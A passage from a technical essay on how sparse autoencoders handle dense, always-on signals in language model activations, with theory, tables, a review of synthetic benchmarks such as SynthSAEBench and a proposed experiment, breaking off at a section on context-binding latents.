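Dorrell tested the pairwise condition on an SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, using about 4,000 latents that each fire on at least 0.5% of tokens. None of the 7.1 million pairs violated it. The test is lenient, since one token with $j$ strongly active and $k$ off can be enough for a pair to pass. When Dorrell fed the same SAE activations from layer 6, which it was not trained on, there were 22 violations. Of these, 18 involved a single latent that fired at each of the first 40 positions of a text. On layer 8 activations, that latent fires on 6% to 38%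 of tokens at those positions.

If the dictionary has spare latents that never fire, stability also requires that no token has a reconstruction error longer than $t$. A spare latent will therefore start to fire for a dense signal that often exceeds $t$. All these conditions are necessary but not sufficient for a dictionary to be optimal.

### Strength against threshold

Suppose each active latent adds $t^2$ to the loss. Coding a value $g$ exactly removes $g^2$ of squared error, so it lowers the loss only if $|g| > t$. How much of a dense coordinate gets coded therefore depends on the ratio of its standard deviation $s$ to the threshold $t$. Zhu and colleagues get the same rule with a loss that counts half the squared error and adds $\lambda$ per active latent, which makes the threshold $\sqrt{2\lambda}$.

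If $g$ is Gaussian, each member of the pair fires on a fraction $1 - \Phi(t/s)$ of tokens, where $\Phi$ is the normal cumulative distribution function. The share of variance left over comes from the values between $-t$ and $t$:

$$\frac{1}{s^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[g^2;\, |g| < t\big] = 2\Phi(\tau) - 1 - 2\tau\phi(\tau), \qquad \tau = t/s,$$

where $\phi$ is the normal density. An L1 penalty with the same threshold leaves more, since it also shrinks every coded value by $t$.

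| Strength $s$ | Each latent fires on | Active latents per token | Variance left, exact coding | Variance left, L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5t$ | 2% | 0.05 | 74% | 92% |
| $t$ | 16% | 0.32 | 20% | 52% |
| $2t$ | 31% | 0.62 | 3% | 19% |
| $5t$ | 42% | 0.84 | 0.2% | 4% |

The signal is equally dense in all four rows and differs only in strength. A Gaussian coordinate produces two dense latents by the 10% convention once $s$ exceeds about $0.78t$. Below that, its latents look sparse, and most of the signal ends up in the reconstruction error. Counting dense latents therefore undercounts weak dense signals. The count also changes with the sparsity setting, because a lower L0 means a higher threshold, which moves a given coordinate up the table.

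### What dense coordinates cost the sparse features

A TopK SAE has no fixed threshold and keeps only the $k$ largest latent activations on each token. Suppose $k = 40$, ten dense coordinates are active on every token, and 34 sparse features are active on a given token. If the SAE codes all ten dense coordinates, 30 latents remain for the sparse features, so at least four of those features go uncoded.

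But the SAE can often reduce its error by skipping some of the ten dense coordinates on a given token. If all the directions are perpendicular, coding a coefficient removes its square from the error, so the ideal choice is to keep the 40 largest of the 44 coefficients by magnitude. Dense coordinates are often close to zero, and skipping them then adds little error. The next table gives the average number of sparse features that the ideal choice drops per token, assuming that the dense coordinates are independent Gaussians with standard deviation $s$ and that every active sparse feature has strength $a$.

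| Dense strength | Dense share of squared length | Sparse features lost, $k=40$ | Sparse features lost, $k=34$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s = a$ | 23% | 0.02 | 3.2 |
| $s = 2a$ | 54% | 0.7 | 6.2 |
| $s = 10a$ | 97% | 3.2 | 9.2 |

With 40 slots, the SAE loses nearly the full four features per token only when the dense coordinates are much stronger than the sparse ones. Setting $k$ to 34, the true number of sparse features, is worse, because the SAE then loses 3.2 features per token even when the dense coordinates are no stronger than the sparse ones. These numbers count only the features that get no slot. A budget that is too small may also distort the directions an SAE learns, and measuring that takes experiments with planted features.

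Whether a dense coordinate removes more variance per slot than a sparse feature depends on which of its values the SAE codes. Coding the dense coordinate on every token removes $s^2$ per slot on average, and coding a sparse feature removes $a^2$. If the SAE codes only values with magnitude above $t = s$, the pair removes 80% of the coordinate's variance with 0.32 slots per token, or about $2.5s^2$ per slot. Coding the remaining small values would take 0.68 more slots per token and remove about $0.3s^2$ per slot.

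The number of dictionary columns is also limited, and this limit favors dense signals much more. An antipodal pair uses two columns and can remove up to $s^2$ of squared error per token. A sparse feature that is active on 1% of tokens uses one column and removes only $0.01a^2$ per token on average. If $s = a$, each column in the pair reduces the average error by up to 50 times as much as the sparse feature's column. So if the dictionary is too small to represent everything, the dictionary with the lowest loss will usually include the dense coordinates and leave out the rarest features.

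### Variation spread over many directions

The same total variance gets different treatment when it is spread over more directions. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, prove a result of this kind for activations of the form

$$h = a v_1 + b g.$$

In this formula $v_1$ is a fixed direction with constant strength $a$, and $g$ is Gaussian noise spread equally over $k - 1$ other directions, with an expected squared length of 1. The dictionary contains exactly these $k$ directions, which are perpendicular, and the codes may be negative. The loss is the squared error plus $\lambda$ times the total absolute activation. An L1 penalty then shrinks the $v_1$ coefficient by $\lambda/2$, no matter how many directions $g$ occupies. The expected squared length of the code for the spread-out part is at most

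$$b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b},$$

which falls exponentially as $k$ grows.

Spreading a variance of $b^2$ over $k - 1$ directions gives each one a standard deviation of $s = b/\sqrt{k-1}$, while the threshold stays at $t = \lambda/2$. If the threshold is half of $b$, the threshold table shows that L1 coding leaves 19% of the variance in the residual with one direction ($s = 2t$), 52% with four ($s = t$), 92% with 16, and almost all of it with 100.

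The TopK version is milder because a TopK SAE always uses all $K$ of its slots. The expected share of the spread-out energy it captures is at most $\frac{K}{k-1}(2\ln(2(k-1)) + 2)$. With 40 slots and 1,000 directions, this bound is 69%, but it is loose. A direct calculation for Gaussian coordinates gives about 24%, still a large share for 4% of the coordinates.

Ma and colleagues use the theorem to explain why an SAE latent that seems to track reasoning may only track words that accompany it, such as "wait". Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they inserted a few associated tokens into text without reasoning, and between 45% and 90% of such candidate latents fired. This result is consistent with the theorem but doesn't test it, because latents that respond to words could arise in other ways. Ma and colleagues describe the theory's value as motivational.

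The theorem implies that an SAE codes the few directions where the dense component $Ug$ is strong and drops the directions where it is weak. If the spectrum of $Ug$ falls off gradually, the boundary between the coded and uncoded parts depends on the penalty and doesn't correspond to anything in the language model.

### Separating dense from sparse

Even if an SAE has enough slots for $Ug$, the directions of its dense latents may be arbitrary. If $g$ is Gaussian with the same variance in all $r$ directions, rotating it doesn't change the distribution of the activations. An SAE with $r$ antipodal pairs then has the same loss for every rotation of the pairs, so two training runs can learn different axes.

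If the variances differ, the loss does select axes, but they may not be the ones the language model uses. For example, if the principal components of a two-dimensional signal have variances 9 and 1, antipodal pairs of latents along those components have an L1 penalty proportional to $3 + 1 = 4$, ignoring shrinkage. If the pairs are rotated by 45 degrees, each axis has a variance of 5 and the penalty is proportional to $2\sqrt5 \approx 4.5$. Among perpendicular axes, the L1 penalty is therefore lowest along the principal components. If the model wrote two separate signals along two other directions in the plane, the dense latents would mix them.

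Covariance alone cannot distinguish the dense subspace from the sparse features, because frequent features and features that fire together also produce large principal components. For example, if 20 perpendicular features of strength 1 are each active on 5% of tokens and fire independently, each direction has a variance of 0.0475. If they always fire together, they share a single principal component with a variance of 0.95. An always-on Gaussian signal with that variance along the same direction would have the same covariance.

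Higher moments can distinguish some of these cases. Skewness is the average cube of the deviation from the mean, measured in standard deviations, and kurtosis is the average fourth power. The table gives both for several kinds of coefficient, assuming that sparse features have fixed strength.

| Coefficient | Skewness | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| Always-on Gaussian | 0 | 3 |
| Always on, $+3$ or $-3$ equally often | 0 | 1 |
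| Feature on 5% of tokens | 4.1 | 18 |
| Feature on 21% of tokens | 1.4 | 3 |
| Feature on 40% of tokens | 0.4 | 1.2 |

Kurtosis easily distinguishes a rare feature from a Gaussian signal, but a feature that fires on 21% of tokens has the same kurtosis as a Gaussian, and only its skewness distinguishes the two. Both statistics also lose power when many features overlap with the same direction. The sum of 100 independent, equally weighted features, each active on 5% of tokens, has a skewness of 0.4 and a kurtosis of 3.15. With 10,000 features, the sum would be hard to tell from a dense Gaussian signal.

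Statisticians have studied a related problem called robust PCA. The data form a matrix $M = L + S$, where $L$ has low rank and most entries of $S$ are zero, and the task is to recover both parts. *Stable Principal Component Pursuit* (2010) notes that a single grossly corrupted entry is enough to break ordinary PCA, much as the first token of each text dominated PC1 in GPT-2. The robust method minimizes the sum of the singular values of $L$ plus a multiple of the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $S$. Under suitable conditions, it recovers $L$ and $S$ exactly with high probability.

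These conditions exclude cases where the two parts look alike. *Robust Principal Component Analysis?* (2009) requires incoherence, meaning that the singular vectors of $L$ are spread over many entries, so that $L$ is not sparse. It also assumes that the non-zero entries of $S$ fall in random places, so that $S$ does not have low rank. *Robust Subspace Learning* (2017) gives an example of a sparse $S$ that has low rank. If the same $m$ rows of $S$ are non-zero in every column, then $S$ has rank at most $m$.

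To apply this to an SAE, let the columns be tokens and the rows be sparse features, and assume we know the feature directions. An $S$ with fixed rows is then a group of features that is on for every token, which can't be distinguished from a dense component. *Robust Subspace Learning* also gives a limit on how often a row can be non-zero: a fraction $1/r$ of the columns when $L$ has rank $r$. If the dense component had rank ten, every sparse feature would have to fire on fewer than 10% of tokens, and even with rank three, a feature that fires on 40% of tokens would be too frequent.

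Random placement is unrealistic for text, where features cluster by topic and position. *Robust Matrix Decomposition with Outliers* (2010) also calls the assumption unrealistic for other uses of the method, and proves recovery without it. Its guarantee, however, allows fewer non-zero entries in $S$, by a factor of roughly the rank of $L$.

A more basic obstacle is that we don't know the feature directions. The sparse part of an activation is sparse only in a dictionary that the SAE has yet to learn, and it is not sparse in the 768 coordinates of the residual stream. The robust PCA theorems therefore show which kinds of data make separation hopeless, but they do not guarantee that an SAE, or any other method, can separate $Ug$ from the features in real activations.

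### Where language models break the assumptions

The calculations above treat the dense coordinates as Gaussian, perpendicular to the sparse features and independent of them. None of these assumptions holds well in language models.

The position signal, which Song and Zhong found follows a smooth curve, is the clearest case of a dense signal that is not Gaussian. By Dorrell's ray argument, a large dictionary should code a curve that bends around the bias with a series of latents, each covering one stretch of positions, so each could fire on few tokens. Massive activations are even further from Gaussian.

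Because of superposition, dictionary directions are not all perpendicular. Theories that assume they are leave out an error that dense signals cause when a sparse feature is read, and the way an encoder can reduce it. If a feature in 768 dimensions overlaps each of ten dense directions about as much as a random direction would, and each dense coordinate has a standard deviation of $10a$, where $a$ is the strength of an active sparse feature, then projecting an activation onto the feature's direction picks up a typical error of about $1.1a$ from the dense part. This is larger than the feature itself. The encoder can avoid most of this error because it has its own weights and need not point in the same direction as the decoder. An encoder direction perpendicular to all ten dense directions removes the dense error and still picks up about 99% of the feature's strength.

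The encoder also limits how far the wide-dictionary results apply to real SAEs. An optimal code can use one latent per token, but an encoder that compares each latent's match with a threshold will often switch on several latents with similar directions. Dorrell notes that the representation in a wide standard SAE will therefore differ from the one in the theory. For data on a single line, the encoder makes no difference, so the result about antipodal pairs carries over to standard L1 SAEs.

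Correlation between the dense and sparse parts has the most direct effect on recovery. Suppose a sparse feature of strength $a$ tends to fire early in a text, and a dense position coordinate has a standard deviation of $2a$. On the tokens where the feature fires, the position coordinate averages half a standard deviation above its mean. If the SAE does not code the position coordinate, the decoder column that minimizes squared error is the average of what remains to be reconstructed on the tokens where the latent fires. That average is $a$ along the feature's direction plus $a$ along the position direction, so the column has a cosine of 0.71 with the true feature. If an antipodal pair of latents codes the position coordinate in full, the column can point along the feature.

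## Tests on synthetic data with planted features

The theory predicts that strong dense coordinates will take slots from sparse features, and that dense coordinates the SAE doesn't encode will tilt the directions it learns for correlated features. Synthetic data with planted features can test both predictions, but only if the generator includes dense signals in the activations.

### What the generators contain

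Most generators extend the Bernoulli-Gaussian model, which dictionary learning researchers used before SAEs existed. The experimenter draws random unit vectors $d_i$ as features. In each synthetic activation, feature $i$ fires with probability $p_i$, with a coefficient drawn from a Gaussian distribution. Versions for SAEs usually replace negative coefficients with zero. The activation is the sum of the features that fired, each multiplied by its coefficient, so it has no offset or always-on part.

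In the basic toy models of Elhage and colleagues, a small network learns the feature directions during training. All features are equally sparse, so either all of them fire often or none do.

Bag-of-Words Superposition (BOWS), from Prieto and colleagues, takes its features from real text. Each feature represents one of the 10,000 most frequent words in a Wikipedia corpus and equals 1 if that word appears in a block of 20 lines or paragraphs. An autoencoder compresses these 10,000 values into, for example, 1,000 dimensions, and the compressed vector serves as the activation. Because some words tend to occur together, the data has an approximately low-rank covariance. BOWS omits common stop-words and prepositions. Words like "the" and "of" would appear in nearly every block, so leaving them out removes the features that would come closest to an always-on signal.

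Prieto and colleagues built BOWS to study how networks arrange features. When the compression was tight, or when training penalized large weights, the autoencoder gave related words similar directions, so "December" helped reconstruct "Christmas". Storing 10,000 features with separate unit-length directions takes a total squared weight of about 10,000, while projecting them onto a 1,000-dimensional subspace takes only 1,000. The Bernoulli-Gaussian model has no such clusters because its directions are random.

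The most detailed generator is SynthSAEBench, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso released in February 2026. Its standard configuration plants 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and 34 of them are active on an average token. The firing probabilities follow a power law, from 0.4 for the most frequent feature to 0.0005 for the rarest, which implies that about 15 features fire on more than 10% of tokens. An active feature has a strength of roughly 4 to 5. The configuration arranges 10,880 of the features in 128 trees, where a child can fire only when its parent does, and at most one child of each parent can fire at a time.

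SynthSAEBench also has a constant offset, but its length is only 0.5, while the activations have an average length of 28. The mean of the activations is much larger than the offset because coefficients are never negative. The most frequent feature alone adds $0.4 \times 5 = 2$ to the mean along its own direction, and all the features together give a mean of length about 5. The mean still accounts for only about 3% of the average squared length. For the offset to account for a third, it would need a length of about 16, more than thirty times the planted value.

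The benchmark's low-rank matrix enters at the step that decides which features fire. The generator draws one Gaussian number per feature,

$$g = F\epsilon + \sqrt{\delta} \odot \eta,$$

and feature $i$ fires if $g_i$ exceeds a threshold that gives it the right probability. The vector $\epsilon$ holds 25 random numbers that all features share, $F$ sets how strongly each feature responds to them, and $\eta$ is independent noise that $\sqrt{\delta}$ scales feature by feature. For a typical feature, the shared part $F_i\epsilon$ has a standard deviation of 0.5. A feature that fires on 1% of tokens overall therefore fires on about 1.7% of them when its shared part is one standard deviation above average, and on about 0.05% when it is one below.

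The 25 shared numbers affect the activation only by making some features fire together more often than chance, which changes its covariance slightly. The most frequent feature has a variance of about 6 along its direction, out of a total of about 780, so PC1 holds around 1% of the variance. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose the activation lengths to match layer 10 of Pythia-160M, where Delisle and Tan measured a PC1 share of 45%. Outlier tokens, which the benchmark also leaves out, probably account for much of that 45%.

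| Generator | Constant offset | Features firing on over 10% of tokens | Signed always-on coordinates | Low-rank covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernoulli-Gaussian | None | Only if the experimenter sets high probabilities | None | None |
| Toy models of superposition | None | All or none, in the basic version | None | None, though some runs correlate pairs of features |
| Bag-of-Words Superposition | None | Probably some, without stop-words | None | Yes, from words that occur together |
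| SynthSAEBench | Length 0.5, against 28 for the activations | About 15, the highest at 40% | None | Faint |

Two other recent tests also use the purely sparse sum, with no offset or dense term. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the task harder by planting 3,200 features with an expansion factor (the ratio of dictionary size to dimensions) of 32, where earlier tests typically used about 2. *Beyond SAEs* (October 2026) runs 16 configurations with a million activations each, and every feature within a configuration fires with the same probability.

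### Recovery on SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 4,096 latents, each on 200 million activations. They deliberately made the SAEs narrower than the planted dictionary because, in their view, SAEs for language models always have fewer latents than the model has features. They varied L0 from 15 to 45, with five random seeds for each value.

The tests also included two designs besides L1, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs. A Matryoshka SAE must also reconstruct the activation from only its first 128, first 512 and first 2,048 latents, which pushes common, general features to the front of the dictionary. A Matching Pursuit SAE picks its latents one at a time, each time choosing the one that best matches the part of the activation not yet reconstructed. The Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1, with F1 peaking at about 0.88, but their reconstruction was poor. The Matching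 Pursuit SAEs reconstructed best but scored badly on both measures of feature recovery.

For comparison, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a logistic regression probe (a linear classifier fitted to labeled examples) for each of the 4,096 most frequent features. The probes reached an average F1 of 0.974. This is not strictly comparable with the SAEs' 0.88, because the SAE score averages over latents, whichever features they match, and each probe's threshold was tuned to maximize its F1. Still, a linear readout of the activations can detect the features almost perfectly, so most of the SAEs' shortfall comes from how SAEs learn. None of it comes from dense signals, because the data contain almost none. Any damage from a dense component would therefore have to be measured against an F1 of 0.88.

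The ablations change the sparse part of the data in several ways:

- When they shrank the space to 256 dimensions, which increases the overlap between features, reconstruction got worse for every design except Matching Pursuit, which reconstructed better while its recovery scores fell.
- Stronger correlations between features improved reconstruction for most designs and slightly lowered F1.
- Varying the rank of the correlation matrix from 1 to 100 had almost no effect.
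- When they made the strength of each feature vary more from token to token, F1 fell for every design, because weak firings are hard to distinguish from interference. At the highest setting, the simple L1 SAE had the best MCC, which they could not explain.

The result on rank has little bearing on dense subspaces, because that rank is only the number of shared variables that influence which features fire. The result on varying strengths is more relevant, since dense coordinates also produce many small values that an SAE must either code or ignore. But the features in that test still fire rarely and keep one sign, unlike dense coordinates.

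### Too small a budget

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides the best evidence on what an SAE does when its L0 is too low. Its first generator has five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions, each firing on 40% of tokens, so the true L0 is 2. Feature 0 is positively correlated with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with one another. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions correctly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then started another SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the other four features each picked up a component of feature 0. When the correlations were negative, the component was negative.

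The cause is the same as for the uncoded position coordinate in the theory. At an L0 of 1.8, the SAE has to leave some firings uncoded, and a latent whose direction is tilted toward a correlated feature reduces the resulting error.

A larger generator has 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and a true L0 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give as 11 (the stated probabilities add up to 9.9). An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed features, and the latents for frequent features were the worst. With an L0 of 18, the SAE also mixed features, but many latents were still correct. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true features had 4.88. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is below the true value, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the error, so training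 moves away from it.

The damage is also hard to undo. An SAE whose L0 was lowered from 20 to 11 during training still found the correct features, but one whose L0 was raised from 2 to 11 did not fully recover.

These generators have no offset or signed always-on signal, but nearly all of their features fire often. Under the 10% convention of Sun and colleagues, all five latents of a perfect SAE would count as dense in the small version, and 41 of 50 in the large one. So an SAE can represent frequent, positive features correctly if its budget is large enough.

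A dense component could produce the same shortage of slots. In the earlier example with ten dense coordinates, an SAE with 34 slots dropped 9% to 27% of the active sparse features, and in the five-feature experiment a 10% shortfall was enough to mix the features. For real SAEs, the counts from Rajamanoharan and colleagues give a rough ceiling. Fewer than 80 dense latents, each firing on at most half the tokens, would take fewer than 40 slots of a budget of up to 100.

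There are reasons to expect milder damage than in the toy experiments. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that even small correlations cause mixing, but the tilt shrinks as the correlation does. In SynthSAEBench, where most pairs of features are only weakly correlated, increasing the correlations lowered F1 only slightly. Practitioners can also raise L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b did best on probing tasks with an L0 of around 200, while many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. Dense latents count toward that 200. If there are many of them, part of the evidence that public SAEs are too sparse is instead evidence of a dense component, and these experiments can't distinguish the two.

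### Checking the metrics used on real models

SynthSAEBench is also a check on the scores that researchers use when they don't know the true features. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026), Chanin applied three such scores to 35 SAEs trained on the benchmark and compared the resulting rankings with the SAEs' MCC and F1 against the planted features.

Sparse probing, which trains a classifier on the few latents most informative about a label, did best. With 16 latents, its rank correlation with MCC was between 0.49 and 0.87 on tasks that involved features the SAEs should have learned. Targeted probe perturbation, which measures whether removing a few latents harms the classifier for one class without harming those for related classes, had a correlation of −0.03 at its standard setting of ten latents. Spurious correlation removal deletes latents to remove an unwanted association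 from a biased classifier. Its correlation was 0.65 at the standard setting of ten latents removed but −0.64 with 500. With ten removed, it also ranked a perfect SAE, built from the planted features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

Chanin's results changed across three variants of the data. Features fired half as often in the first and 1.5 times as often in the second, and their strengths varied 2.5 times as much in the third. The correlation for spurious correlation removal ranged from 0.90 with more variable strengths to −0.10 with more frequent firing. Sparse probing is supposed to be uninformative about features too rare for the SAE to have learned, but its correlation with MCC on such features rose from 0.13 when features fired less often to 0.73 when they fired more often. These figures are noisy, because each variant had only five trained SAEs and one seed. But if a moderate change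 in firing rates can alter what a score measures, adding an always-on component could too, and none of the variants includes one.

Another problem with using sparse probing to look for damage from dense signals is that it uses only the encoder's output. When Chanin shuffled the decoder columns of an SAE for Gemma-2-2b, the SAE's sparse probing accuracy fell only from 0.858 to 0.857. Sparse probing would therefore miss a dense component that tilted the decoder directions without changing when latents fire.

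### The nearest direct tests

A limited search found no published experiment that adds an always-on low-rank component to planted sparse features and varies its size, though informal ones may exist on blogs or forums. Two related works cover parts of the question.

*On Optimality Conditions for Auto-Encoder Signal Recovery* (Arpit, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) shows theoretically that an autoencoder can approximately recover a sparse signal if its weight vectors have unit length and overlap little, and its bias is close to the negative of the data mean. An SAE that subtracts its decoder bias can meet the last condition by learning the mean. This supports the expectation that a constant offset does little harm once the SAE has learned its bias. However, the mean isn't the ideal bias for frequent features, and under a small L1 penalty the ideal bias is the median.

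*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) comes closest to planting a dense subspace. Each synthetic activation is a sum of points on a few of 48 shapes, such as circles, spheres and spirals, plus noise. Each shape lies in its own small subspace. TopK SAEs captured these subspaces best at an intermediate level of sparsity, so the sparsity level matters for signals with several signed coordinates, as it does for single features. But each shape is present in only some activations, so none of them uses up active latents on every token.

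### The missing experiment

The simplest direct test would add a dense component $Ug$ to the standard SynthSAEBench data, where $U$ has $r$ perpendicular unit columns and each entry of $g$ is an independent Gaussian with standard deviation $s$. The experimenter would vary the rank $r$ and the share $v$ of the total variance that $Ug$ accounts for. Since the sparse part has a variance of about 780, the two determine the strength of each coordinate:

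$$s^2 = \frac{v}{1-v}\cdot\frac{780}{r}.$$

The equations of SynthSAEBench already allow a dense, signed signal. A feature with firing probability 1, a mean strength of $4s$ and a standard deviation of $s$ is almost never cut off at zero, so it almost always equals a constant $4s$ plus a signed Gaussian signal. Setting the bias to cancel the constant leaves only the signal.

If every active sparse feature has strength 5 and all directions are perpendicular, an ideal SAE with a fixed budget of 34 would lose one sparse feature for each dense coordinate that exceeds 5 in absolute value, or $2r(1-\Phi(5/s))$ features per token on average. The table gives this formula's predictions, which nobody appears to have tested.

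| Dense share of variance | $r=1$ | $r=4$ | $r=16$ | $r=64$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| 30% | 0.8 | 2.3 | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.6 | 9.8 |

The loss is largest at an intermediate rank. With one dense direction, the SAE loses at most one feature per token, however strong the signal. With very many directions, each coordinate is too weak to take a slot. At a 50% share, the loss peaks at about ten features, at a rank of about 45. Mixing should show up first in the cells with more than 3.4 lost features, because their shortfall is over 10%, as in the five-feature experiment.

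Each combination needs several budgets, including a fixed budget of 34 and one raised by the rank to $34 + r$. The raised budget should restore recovery when the dense coordinates are strong, but overshoot when they are weak. With 64 directions and a 10% share, the SAE would have 98 slots, nearly three times the true L0, for 34 features and dense coordinates that are hardly worth coding. A budget of 34 plus the number in the table should do better than either, because it adds only the slots that dense coordinates would otherwise take. A run with the raised budget but no dense component would show how much the extra slots alone matter.

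A separate risk is that very large budgets can themselves produce dense latents. Gao and colleagues found that in GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, TopK SAEs began to learn many dense latents at around 256 active latents per token, and especially at 512. They suggest that such an SAE may learn the directions with the most variance, much as PCA does. Budgets of up to 98 should stay well below that range, but a sweep to much higher ranks would reach it, and dense latents would then no longer be evidence that the SAE had found $Ug$.

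A second version would make the dense part correlate with the sparse features, as position does in language models. This is easy in SynthSAEBench because its 25 shared numbers already influence which features fire. Adding $sU\epsilon$ to the activation, with $r = 25$, would turn these numbers into a dense signal. For a feature that fires on 1% of tokens, the average of $sU\epsilon$ on the tokens where it fires has length about $1.33s$. If $s$ is half the strength of a feature, the dense part holds about 17% of the variance, and under the formula above the SAE would code only about 5% of its values. The best decoder column for the feature would then have a cosine of about 0.83 with the true direction. With independent $g$ of the same strength, the direction should be almost unaffected. Weak, correlated dense signals should therefore harm directions most, even though they take almost no slots.

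MCC and F1 suit only the sparse features, so the experimenter should set aside the latents whose decoder columns lie mostly in the span of $U$ and score the rest against the sparse features alone. A separate score should measure the share of the variance of $Ug$ that the SAE reconstructs. Logistic regression probes would serve as a control. If their F1 stays near 0.97 while the SAE's falls, the features can still be decoded from the activations and the SAE is failing to recover them.

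SAE width also matters, because an SAE with 4,096 latents cannot track all 16,384 features. Its best L0 is therefore below 34, and Chanin found that Matryoshka SAEs had their best F1 at an L0 of about 25 to 30. A dictionary of at least $16{,}384 + 2r$ latents would isolate the effect of the slot budget. Tests at the standard width would then show whether dense signals also displace rare features when there are too few latents.

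Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report that training one SAE of the standard width takes 15 to 20 minutes on one H100 GPU. Twelve combinations of rank and share, three budgets and five seeds make 180 SAEs, or a modest 45 to 60 GPU-hours for each SAE design. The same data could also be used to score designs that give the SAE a separate low-rank path.

Two simpler additions would cover the other dense signals. The first varies the length of the constant offset from 0.5 to well above 28. This length should not affect recovery by the end of training, though an SAE whose bias starts at zero may learn more slowly. The second replaces part of $Ug$ with a smooth curve that depends on position in the text, and makes some features fire more often at early positions.

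A result on synthetic data would still leave open whether real dense signals behave like Gaussian ones. An experimenter could get closer by planting sparse features with known directions and firing times in real activations, so that the background has its real structure. They could then vary the background, for example by scaling the top principal components of the activations up or down after excluding outlier tokens. But scaling a principal component also scales the parts of the model's own sparse features that lie along it, so a change in recovery could come from those features as well as from the dense signal. Planted features that fire at random would also lack the correlations with position and topic that the second version predicts to be the most harmful, so the experimenter would have to tie their firing to the text.

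## What dense latents track in real models

The Gaussian coordinates in the proposed synthetic test carry no information that a language model could use. In a real model, we can check what a trained SAE's dense latents track and how editing the directions they occupy changes the model's output. Sun and colleagues did both for Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model with 26 layers, numbered 0 to 25. They used one Gemma Scope SAE per layer, each a JumpReLU SAE with about 16,000 latents, trained on the residual stream.

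Most of the dense latents come in antipodal pairs. For every pair of latents, Sun and colleagues multiplied the cosine between the encoder directions by the cosine between the decoder directions. A latent's antipodality score is its largest product with any other latent. Two nearly identical latents would also score close to 1, but a separate check found none. Most latents with a density above 30% scored above 0.9, and the same trend held in TopK SAEs for GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B. Dorrell's theory predicts such pairs for signed signals, so it often makes more sense to interpret the line that two latents share than either latent alone.

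Sun and colleagues used automated tests to sort the dense latents into six classes. The tests provide very different kinds of evidence.

| Class | Test | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation with distance from a text boundary above 0.4 or below −0.4 | Correlation |
| Context-binding | More than 75% of the changes caused by steering go in the intended direction | Intervention |
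| Nullspace | More than 0.2 of the encoder direction's length lies in ten directions that the output layer nearly ignores | Weights, then intervention on some latents |
| Alphabet | At least 90 of the 100 most promoted, or most suppressed, tokens start with the same character | Weights |
| Meaningful-word | Part of speech predicts firing with an AUC above 0.75 | Correlation |
| Principal-component | Cosine with PC1 above 0.75 | Geometry |

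Sun and colleagues describe the cutoffs as reasonable choices for illustration. When a latent passed two tests, they assigned it to the class whose test they trusted more, and they trusted the principal-component test least.

### Position

To find position latents, Sun and colleagues ran 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens through the model and projected each activation onto each dense latent's decoder direction. They then computed Spearman's rank correlation between the projection and the token's distance from the start of the text, the last newline and the last period, as proxies for position in the text, paragraph and sentence. Sampling noise is negligible with five million tokens, but a latent that barely passes the 0.4 threshold could mostly follow something else, because a rank correlation of 0.4 accounts for only 16% of the variance in ranks.

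The test uses the projection rather than the latent's activation because Sun and colleagues expected the direction to carry position whether or not the latent exceeds its threshold. If one latent in an antipodal pair passes, the other therefore passes too, and the test counts one position signal as two latents.

Sentence and paragraph latents are prominent before layer 10, while latents that track distance from the start of the text appear throughout the model. The sentence and paragraph latents are hard to tell apart, since periods and newlines tend to occur together. When Sun and colleagues inserted extra newlines for formatting, a paragraph latent at layer 5 was unaffected, so it seems to follow real paragraph breaks rather than the newline character.

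An SAE can also represent position without dense latents. Chughtai and Lau (2024), in *Understanding Positional Features in Layer 0 SAEs*, studied an SAE with 24,576 latents trained on the input to GPT-2 small's first layer. This input is the sum of a token embedding and a learned position embedding, so they could compute every possible activation and vary either part alone. For each latent, they averaged the activation over all tokens at each position and used the highest average as the latent's positional score.

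Only about 50 latents had a substantial score, and almost none of them responded to particular tokens. The first few positions had latents of their own, and each of the other latents covered a limited range of positions. Before the activation function, a latent's value rose and fell with position roughly like a sine wave, but it rose above zero only once within the 128 positions that the SAE saw in training. If 50 latents divided 128 positions without overlap, each would fire on about 2% of tokens on average, so they would not count as dense. Dorrell's ray argument predicts that latents will divide up a curve in this way.

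A rank correlation test would also miss a latent that fires only in the middle of a text, because its activation doesn't rise or fall steadily with distance. The dense position latents in Gemma 2 2B may therefore be only part of how its SAEs represent position.

When Chughtai and Lau applied the SAE to positions past 128, its reconstruction error became worse than that of a random vector of similar norm. The positional latents fired as if the token were earlier in the text, and latents for particular tokens also misfired. For example, a latent that normally responds to arrows such as "->" fired on the token "leep". This shows in a real model the interference that the theory describes, where a dense signal the SAE hasn't learned disrupts its detection of sparse features. Chughtai and Lau doubt that the problem with later positions matters for newer models, since SAEs for Pythia, which encodes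 position by rotation, don't seem to have it.

### Context-binding

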